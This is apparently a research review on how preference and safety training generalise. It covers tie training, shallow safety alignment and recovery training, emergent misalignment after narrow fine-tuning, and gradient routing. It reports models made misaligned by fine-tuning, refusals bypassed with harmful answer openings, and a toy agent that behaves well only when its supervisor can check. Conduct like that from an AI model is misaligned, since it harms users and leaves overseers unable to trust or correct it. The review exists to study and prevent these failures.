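Good ties may be expensive to collect, so it helps to choose the most useful ones. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model on the ordinary pairs, measures its margin on each candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins, whichever response the model prefers. Measuring the margins requires only running the model. A more exact method also estimates how the whole model would readjust after training on each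 tie, but it did no better in the language-model tests.

A 1B Llama model trained with 500 selected ties scored 92.1% on a reversed hotel test, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. The second task, which was closer to alignment, used pairs of responses from a safety dataset in which the safe response always won. The team inserted emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them. To make a tie, they paired the safe response with a copy of itself without emojis. When the unsafe responses had more emojis at test time, the model trained with selected ties chose the safe one 68.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for random ties. Selection helped, but the model still chose the unsafe response in almost a third of these cases, which makes it a poor judge of safety.

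The method assumes a pool of reliable ties already exists. Emojis are easy to delete without changing a response's meaning, but flattery and apparent success are much harder to separate from it.

### Treating preference data as an experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar approach the same problem through causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with estimating the effects of changing something. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment given to a rater, and the rater's choice as the outcome. A reward model has to predict the choice for treatments nobody has tried, and they set out the conditions the data must meet for it to do so.

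One requirement for telling the relevant features apart is that every combination of them can occur. For example, complete answers are rarely short, so a dataset contains few answers that are both complete and short, and a learner needs a lot of data to separate the value of completeness from the value of length. If two features are perfectly correlated, no amount of data can separate them. Ties, which are pairs of answers judged equally good, help because they supply combinations that ordinary data lack.

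When people write their own prompts and then judge the answers, their backgrounds influence both. Medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and may also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices can't separate jargon that makes answers better from jargon that merely suits the people who asked. Ties don't obviously fix this, because two answers equally good for an expert may not be equally good for a patient. Developers could assign prompts to raters at random, or take account of who is rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend targeted interventions, in which researchers alter one characteristic of a response and see how preferences change.

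Their framework also makes the division between causal and spurious features look too neat. The right length for a summary differs from the right length for a story, so length can affect quality differently in different tasks. A learner with a single weight for length can't represent that. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* takes a similarly broad view, treating wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as instances of one problem instead of correcting each separately.

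### Which account the result supports

A reader of the team's post objected that weakening a correlation by changing the dataset is a kind of cheating. The objection is weak as a criticism of the method, since developers are free to choose their data, but stronger as a point about what the result shows about generalisation. If the fix is to add the missing cases, the statistical account of how the model learns was right.

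Both accounts predict that more data of the same kind will help little, so the flat accuracy curve doesn't favour either. The effect of the ties is more informative. The labels in the tied pairs were random, so good hotels with bad lobbies never won systematically, yet the model became much better at choosing such hotels. It learned something closer to indifference to a feature than to a list of new correct answers, and indifference carries over to combinations of features that weren't in training. Someone who favours the structural account could reasonably call that a general rule. The team suggests a similar reading, in which each tie is evidence for a persona that doesn't care about the difference.

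However, according to the theory, ties reduce spurious weight only in the directions in which the tied responses differ. Ties between responses that differ only in length, for example, do not directly reduce the weight on flattery. On this model, the variety of the data limits the correction, as the statistical account would predict.

Real language models may not behave this way. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* says that training could also change a model's beliefs, how it represents features, or which persona it enacts. The team thinks a short fine-tuning run mostly reweights features the model already has, which is plausible but unproven. Their language-model tests used a 1B model and correlations the team had inserted. Neither paper tests ties on a frontier model with natural preference data.

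The most serious practical limit on tie training is the accuracy of the judge that identifies the ties. If raters reward whatever looks good at a glance, a more careful check can find pairs of answers that are equally good, and training on these ties reduces the weight on superficial appeal. But if an answer can fool the careful check too, the ties will contain the same mistake. The team accepts this and says that tie training addresses models that learn the wrong thing from correct labels, not wrong labels.

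To distinguish the two accounts, researchers could train a large model on tied responses that differ only in length and then test it for flattery. If flattery also declined, the model would have learned something more general than the linear theory allows.

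## Why safety training changes mostly the first words of an answer

Tie training changes which features of a response a model favours. A separate problem is how far into the response safety training reaches. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with their base models. For 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer, it used KL divergence to measure how much the chat model's prediction of each token in the answer differed from the base model's. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

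In ordinary use, changing the opening of an answer is nearly enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. The Llama-2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers to such requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1%, because it had already learned in pretraining how refusals usually continue. Several known attacks on aligned models exploit this dependence on the opening words.

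An experiment with harmless data gives more direct evidence that safety depends on the first words of an answer. Fine-tuning the Llama-2 chat model on a summarising task raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When Qi and colleagues strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens and weakly penalised changes to later tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well as it had without the penalties.

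### How the training signal fades

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. The first is that people who write training examples don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. The second is that, in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a harmful opening. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses the reinforcement learning case mathematically, using the RLHF objective but minimising a harm score instead of maximising a reward.

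Let Harm(y) be a score from 0 to 1 for a complete output y, and let hₜ be the expected harm given the first t tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. A new token can raise or lower this expectation. On average it does neither, because the expectation already takes account of every token that might come next. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The changes Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ are therefore uncorrelated with one another, and the variance of harm is the sum of one term for each position:

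Var(Harm) = Σₜ Iₜ, where Iₜ = E[Δₜ²]

Young calls Iₜ the harm information at position t. It measures how much the choice of that token affects the outcome.

Training follows the gradient of average harm with respect to the model's parameters. By a standard identity, this gradient equals the average of Harm(y) · ∇ log P(y). Both factors can be split by token position: Harm(y) is the average harm plus the sum of the changes Δ at each position, and log P(y) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient of one token's log-probability is the score function, which gives the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely.

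Most of the products then average to zero. Any change in expected harm before position t is already fixed when the model picks token t, and the score function averages to zero over the possible tokens. Any change after position t averages to zero given the text so far. Only the products from the same position remain:

∇E[Harm] = Σₜ E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

A position therefore gets a training signal only if some tokens there lead to more expected harm than others. If the first k tokens determine whether the output is harmful, later tokens can't change hₜ, and the covariance there is exactly zero. The smallest such k is the harm horizon. Beyond it, only the KL penalty remains, which keeps the model close to the base model.

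Suppose the first token alone determines whether an answer is harmful, and it is harmful with probability 0.5. Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it, so the first token accounts for all the variance, 0.25. Now suppose the model corrects a harmful start at the second token with probability 0.2. Expected harm is then 0.4 before the first token, and 0.8 after a harmful first token or 0 after a safe one. The last column of the table shows the same model after training has made harmful starts rare.

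| | First token decides | Correction possible | Correction possible, 1% harmful starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm at the start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| Variance from first token | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.0063 |
| Variance from second token | 0 | 0.08 | 0.0016 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.0079 |

If a single parameter sets the log-odds of continuing harmfully at the second token, the gradient for that parameter equals the second token's variance. This gradient falls by a factor of 50 between the last two columns, while the model still corrects only one in five harmful starts. So even where a later token could matter, success at the first token removes most of the gradient that would improve it.

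Young also proves that the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of Iₜ. When the weight on harm is small and each position has its own parameters, the final KL divergence at that position is at most proportional to Iₜ. If openings carry most of the harm information, these bounds explain the shape of the curve Qi and colleagues measured.

### Training on fixed answers

The formula averages over answers the model writes itself, so it doesn't directly describe DPO or supervised fine-tuning, which train a model on fixed answers. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for those methods from a different starting point. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the remaining tokens confidently, so training on them changes the model little. The proof assumes the model is nearly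 certain of those tokens. In the two Llama base models they measured, the average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5, so the assumption holds loosely at best.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a less formal explanation. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from more terms of the loss than those behind later tokens. All three explanations predict the same curve, so the curve can't show which is right.

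### Rewarding recovery

Young's remedy is to add a recovery objective. It uses partly written harmful answers and penalises the model at every position for assigning a low probability to recovery tokens, such as a "Sorry" that would begin a refusal. Beyond the harm horizon, the best compromise with the KL penalty has a simple form:

log-odds of recovery = log-odds in the base model + β

Here β is the weight of the recovery penalty at that position. If the base model has a 1% chance of recovering, a β of 4.6 raises it to 50%. Deep into a harmful answer, the chance might be one in a million, and raising it to 50% would require a β of about 13.8. Larger values move the model further from the base model, which Young expects could reduce its fluency or knowledge.

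Qi and colleagues had already tried a simple version of this. They trained the Llama-2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse at once, and half the time to refuse after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. After this training, its predictions differed from the base model's much further into harmful answers than before. When an answer already contained 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully in 3% to 5% of cases, compared with 42% to 57% before the training. Its win rate in a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

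As a control, Lyu and colleagues gave the same chat model more training on plain refusals. When an answer began with 25 to 100 harmful tokens, this model still continued harmfully in 75% to 84% of cases, compared with 4% to 21% for a model with recovery training. Recovery generalised only partly to positions not covered in training. When the harmful text came partway through a refusal instead of at the start, the model with recovery training continued it in 18% to 34% of cases.

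### What the theorem assumes

Young's harm score applies to the whole output, and the theorem assumes an early horizon. A grader that scored how much usable detail an answer contains could change its score at the last paragraph, which would make the horizon later. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models and DPO models trained on the first 40% to 50% of each response did about as well as those trained on whole responses. The preference signal was also concentrated early in responses written by people. Half a response is far more than a few tokens, so the position of the preference signal can't fully explain why safety training changes mostly the first words. The rarity of harmful openings in the model's own answers probably explains much of the rest.

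The result about KL divergence assumes that each position has its own parameters, but a transformer uses the same weights at every position. In an appendix, Young allows for shared weights and finds that changing the opening also changes later positions as a side effect. Young also proves that this side effect is uncorrelated with expected harm, but this holds trivially, because expected harm is constant beyond the horizon and nothing can correlate with a constant. Shared weights could still make the model better at recovering from openings it rarely produces.

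Young predicts that an aligned model will differ from its base model late in an answer but be no more likely to recover. Measurements by Bach and colleagues fit the first half of this prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.8 at the start of an answer and still about 0.5 later on. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so a difference late in an answer may have nothing to do with safety. To test the second half, researchers would have to measure the chance of recovery at each position in both models.

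The theorem also leaves out internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal states distinguish harmful answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The distinction is strong when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens. If this is right, the model has a general representation of harm available at any point in an answer, and standard training has connected it to behaviour mainly at the start.

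### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. The martingale argument applies to any sequence of tokens, including these models' output if the reasoning counts as part of y. The horizon is then wherever the outcome is settled, which needn't be in the first words of the answer.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured something close to harm information in four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of reasoning and then five answers from each chain. Fixing the reasoning removed much of the variation in whether the model complied. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety policies, the remaining standard deviation was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so almost none of the variation arose in the answer itself, including its first words.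 They also examined 32 prompts per model for which compliance depended on the reasoning. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger model's outputs) often settled the outcome in its first sentence of reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B settled it gradually.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more pessimistic. They could predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of up to 88%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. Both studies included GPT-OSS-20B, but their findings are compatible because Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which the reasoning mattered, while Ri and colleagues used broad sets. The outcome can also change late. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that the internal signal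 for refusal drops sharply at the end of the reasoning in poorly aligned reasoning models but hardly drops in well-aligned ones.

Recovery training also works here. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started some of a model's reasoning with flawed text during reinforcement learning and rewarded only the final answer. They paired harmful requests with unsafe reasoning, and harmless requests with reasoning that leaned towards refusal. The table gives results for a distilled 8B Llama model.

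| Training | Safe after a flawed start | Safe on ordinary harmful requests | Helpful on harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 57.8% | 90.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, same prompts | 79.2% | 96.8% | 78.0% |
| With flawed starts | 98.7% | 99.7% | 91.9% |

Starting the reasoning with safe text instead made the model less safe than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Young's formula explains why. A safe start largely determines the outcome, so the model gets its reward by continuing and learns little.

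Recovery training can reduce safety in some set-ups. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a related method with and without flawed starts. On one 8B model, training with flawed starts raised a score for recognising danger in the reasoning from 62.9 to 75.1 when the reasoning began badly, but it lowered safety on ordinary prompts in both models tested.

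### More data or a different objective

Young concludes that deep alignment needs a different objective, and that neither more data nor better optimisation will produce it. The control by Lyu and colleagues supports the point about data, since plain refusals left the problem in place. But the line between data and objective is less clear than Young suggests. Qi and colleagues changed the examples but kept the ordinary fine-tuning loss, while Peng and colleagues changed where the reasoning started and kept the reward. In Young's terms these are new objectives, because they average over openings the model would seldom produce itself, though a developer might call them better data.

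The optimisation point is more doubtful for DPO. DPO lowers the probability of a fixed unsafe answer along its whole length, so the answer's later tokens can still provide a signal that reinforcement learning on the model's own answers would miss. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged curriculum suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

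Ordinary safety training therefore changes the model where its examples provide a signal, much as the statistical account predicts. But the shallowness follows from the training objective and the answer openings it averages over, so it isn't evidence that networks can't learn a deeper disposition to refuse. Training on more plain refusals won't produce that disposition, but an objective that also rewards recovery from harmful text might. Results were weaker when the harmful text came partway through a refusal, which suggests that developers will have to vary where the recovery begins.

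## How training on one narrow fault spreads to unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the new examples look unrelated to it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code to which the assistant always replied with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the team had selected and 6% on 48 questions it had registered in advance. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a pre-registered survey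 of experts failed to predict the result.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. Models stayed aligned when they were trained on secure answers to the same requests, and also when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone therefore couldn't explain the misalignment, and Betley and colleagues suggested that it depended on whether the assistant's behaviour implied bad intentions.

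Models trained on the educational version, the second control, can still give misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 models trained this way the unrelated questions in a similar educational frame. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. In Nadaf's runs on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, the educational version led to misaligned answers at least as often as the original (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%).

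### How the finding stands in 2026

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. Every set of incorrect advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and correct advice caused none. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

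The effect is far from universal, though. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the training domain. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

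Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% after would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. The fine-tuning method reached the attention weights in only 16 of the Qwen model's 64 layers, which may be why its score was so low. On the original eight questions, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models, which makes Schreiber and Goldstein's low count less surprising.

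### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow fault

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why a model learns a broad lesson when a narrow one would fit. Models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers, so the group had earlier built cleaner datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. For the new experiments, they rewrote the medical dataset to cover 12 topics and kept two for testing.

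They first tried diluting the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad, and with much less than that it hardly learned to give bad medical advice either. What worked was a penalty. The model minimised

loss on bad medical advice + c · KL divergence from the original model in other domains

so that it paid for any change in how it handled, say, questions about finance.

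| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice elsewhere | under 5% | 0% |
| With the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

A model can therefore learn the narrow fault. The penalty had to be strong because, with a weaker one, some models appeared to have no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made.

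They then compared narrow and general solutions in three forms. One was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations at one layer. The other two were LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. To measure efficiency, they multiplied each solution by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and usually needed a smaller change to do it. To measure stability, they mixed each solution x with noise y at right angles to it:

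x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8 of the solution plus 0.6 of the noise. The narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's at every noise level. Finally, the researchers trained models to the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The steering vectors and the adapters all went back to general misalignment.

The general solution seems to have the advantage under singular learning theory, because it has lower loss and its tolerance of noise suggests lower complexity. But the inference about complexity is shaky, because Nadaf looked for unusually flat directions among the main weight changes in three published misaligned models and found none. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along those changes as along random ones.

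### Why an unconditional rule fits better

It is easy to accept that the general rule is simpler, but odd that it also fits the training data better. Every training question was medical, and on medical questions "give bad advice" and "give bad advice if the question is medical" call for the same answers. When a reader raised this on a forum where the team presented the result, the team replied that a model's test for "medical" is never perfect. They added that the loss penalises even rare failures of that test heavily, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer.

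As an invented example, suppose a generally misaligned model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 each. A conditional model does the same on 98% of the questions, but it misclassifies the other 2% as non-medical and gives those bad answers a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 each. Its average loss is 0.24, more than twice that of the generally misaligned model.

The reader still objected that language models are surely good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Another participant answered that slight doubt is enough to raise the loss, even if the model misjudges nothing. For example, a question about jaw pain could be medical or dental. A model that is 95% sure it is medical has to lower the probability of bad advice from 0.9 to about 0.86, which raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.16. If this is right, a model's confidence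 in bad advice should fall as questions become less obviously medical, but the team hadn't measured this.

Others in the discussion doubted there was much to explain, because the narrow model had to satisfy a second objective, and adding an objective usually worsens performance on the first. This objection is fair for the comparison of losses, but the return to general misalignment still shows that the narrow solution doesn't hold once the penalty is removed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for a better solution, by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. They found no run with clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss.

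The way the bad advice was generated may explain some of the spread, but it can't explain all of it. GPT-4o had written the advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful, and absorbing that instruction may be easier than learning a condition. But Wang and colleagues also got emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning, where the model wrote its own answers and received only a score from a grader that rated wrong answers higher. Zhang and colleagues got it from chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. Downvoted answers caused more misalignment than upvoted ones, although both caused some.

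### A change of character

None of this explains why models link bad medical advice with praise for dictators. One forum participant suggested that pretraining text contains many people who do all such things or none of them, but few who do only some. This fits the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which training selects among characters learned in pretraining and each example is evidence about which one the Assistant is. Someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably not a competent, ethical assistant and may well be malicious, whereas someone who writes flawed code because a teacher requested it is just being helpful. The theory uses this difference to explain the educational control and one method of limiting the spread during training.

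The same reasoning applies to traits that aren't bad. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also put the number of US states at 38, as a nineteenth-century speaker might.

Marks and colleagues also argue that training should work this way because adapting a character the model can already simulate is an easier way to fit the sample conversations than building a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses. This inductive bias favours whichever character best fits the examples, good or bad.

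### Internal features that raise or suppress misalignment

If fine-tuning selects a character, that character should leave visible traces inside the model. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one.

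The most powerful feature, named the "toxic persona", responded in pretraining text mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though behavioural tests did not yet detect misalignment. Reasoning models trained on wrong answers sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

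Losing the old character seems to matter as well as gaining a new one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour, though many of these features did little to misalign the original model when weakened. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

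Nadaf's test is stronger in one respect, because he identified the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. To find them, he had Qwen2.5-14B process the same response twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, so the activations differed only because of that description. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the model without harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the test doesn't show that a model can learn such advice without the misalignment spreading. It also doesn't show that pretraining created these directions, since the model had already been through its chat training.

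### What the persona account leaves unexplained

Emergent misalignment is patchy, whereas a general change of character should appear everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The further away the prompt was, the less harmful the answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they chose the best layer for each combination and averaged over groups of prompts, which hid much of the variation between individual prompts. They also found that the same content caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when written as code than as advice.

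They also dispute that misalignment has a single direction. In one open model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't an evil persona. For comparison, they told ordinary models to act evil and found almost no average relation between distance and harm. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so the average is weak evidence about how personas behave. The relation between distance and harm in the narrowly trained models is harder to explain with a persona.

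Dubiński and colleagues found a more worrying form of the same locality. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. Another model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers describe such models as having conditional personas. This fits the data, but a theory that allows a different character for each context predicts much less than one that allows a single Assistant.

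The kinds of misbehaviour vary as well. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misalignment on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A mixture of villainous personas could produce this, but nobody using the persona account has yet predicted which mixture a dataset will bring out.

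Marks and colleagues themselves leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. In one of their tests, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and broke off before the result. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the base model showed almost no preference. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues also think that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no persona.

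### Two readings of the damage

The main evidence for the view that alignment is brittle is how little training was needed to undo it. Fine-tuning on six thousand examples, none of which argued for harming anyone, undid GPT-4o's safety training in a noticeable share of conversations. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it ended up about as misaligned as the normal one, so safety training gave almost no protection in that experiment. It did help in their reinforcement learning runs.

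But fine-tuning on bad code damaged far more than coding habits, so it must have changed something that many kinds of behaviour share. If good behaviour were a collection of separate habits, only the coding habits should have suffered. The two readings are compatible, because a general trait that is easy to move explains both why a small dataset was enough and why the damage was so broad. Li's and Dubiński's results limit how general the trait is, because its effects weaken or disappear as prompts become less like the training data, as the statistical account predicts.

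If bad traits spread in this way, good ones might too. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of their insecure-code model to 0.1%, and that correct health advice, from an unrelated domain, reduced it to 0.5%. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4o behaved well before it was trained on insecure code and may only have returned to that state. The return may also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained an insecure-code model on 10,000 examples of good conversation, after which it looked aligned on standard questions but still gave occasional misaligned answers when a prompt resembled a coding task. To show that a good trait spreads, researchers would need to start with a model that didn't already have it.

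## Changing how a network learns instead of what it is shown

Most of the remedies so far change the examples or the score. Some researchers instead keep the training data and restrict what training can change inside the network. If good behaviour generalises because of internal structure, this is the most direct way to supply that structure. Many of them test their methods on emergent misalignment. They want a model to learn the narrow task, even a bad one such as writing insecure code, without getting worse elsewhere.

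### Blocking a direction

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Researchers first find a direction v in the model's activations that represents an unwanted concept, then remove it throughout fine-tuning:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h is the list of activations at some layer and v has length 1. Anything the model computes along v disappears before later layers can use it, so it can't lower the loss, and training creates no pressure to strengthen it.

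*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) quotes results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. With concept ablation, the figure was 0.5% or 2.4%, depending on the method used to find the directions. The model still wrote insecure code 85% to 87% of the time, compared with 94% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40% before fine-tuning. So it kept most of what it had learned of the narrow task, unlike the smaller model from which Nadaf removed persona directions.

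Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think ablation removes too much, because the model may have legitimate uses for the direction. Their own method, GRASP, only stops fine-tuning from adding to it. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and find the strongest single pattern in each weight update, described by an output direction u and an input direction w. Then they discard that model and start again, subtracting the pattern from every gradient g:

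g′ = g − (uᵀgw) uwᵀ

Nobody has to label the unwanted trait. If every example has the same malicious flavour, each one pushes the weights the same way and the pushes add up. The task itself covers many kinds of security flaw, which push in different directions. Suppose the trait's average push is a times as strong as the task's, and the task is spread evenly over r directions. With plenty of data, the match between the pattern found and the true one (1 is perfect) is at least

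1 − 2 / (a√r)

The match is at least 0.9 if a is 5 and r is 16, but if a is 1 and r is 4, the lower bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

On the insecure-code test, GRASP left no misaligned answers after three passes through the data, and the model wrote insecure code 92% of the time. With a version that found the direction from labelled answers, misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass to 3.3% after two, as the model learned the same trait through other directions. GRASP also partly worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.40 with GRASP.

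The perfect score on insecure code comes from asking eight standard questions 100 times each. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that passed such questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data, so a perfect score doesn't show that the trait is gone.

### Confining the fault to one place

Gradient routing lets a network learn an unwanted ability but controls which part of the network learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) multiply the gradients in each part of a network by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask of 1 lets the example change that part, and a mask of 0 prevents it. The mask doesn't affect how the network computes its answers. After training, the researchers delete the part that holds the unwanted ability.

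In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single dimension of a 303-million-parameter model. Tokens they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that dimension. The researchers call this absorption. Once a region contains a useful feature, that feature helps to predict related text, so the errors on that text shrink and the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same feature.

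They also trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid. The agent could tell when its supervisor was able to check which one it had reached. Agents trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the ghost when the supervisor could check and seek it when the supervisor couldn't. Gradient routing did about as well with 5% of squares checked as the other methods did with six times as much checking.

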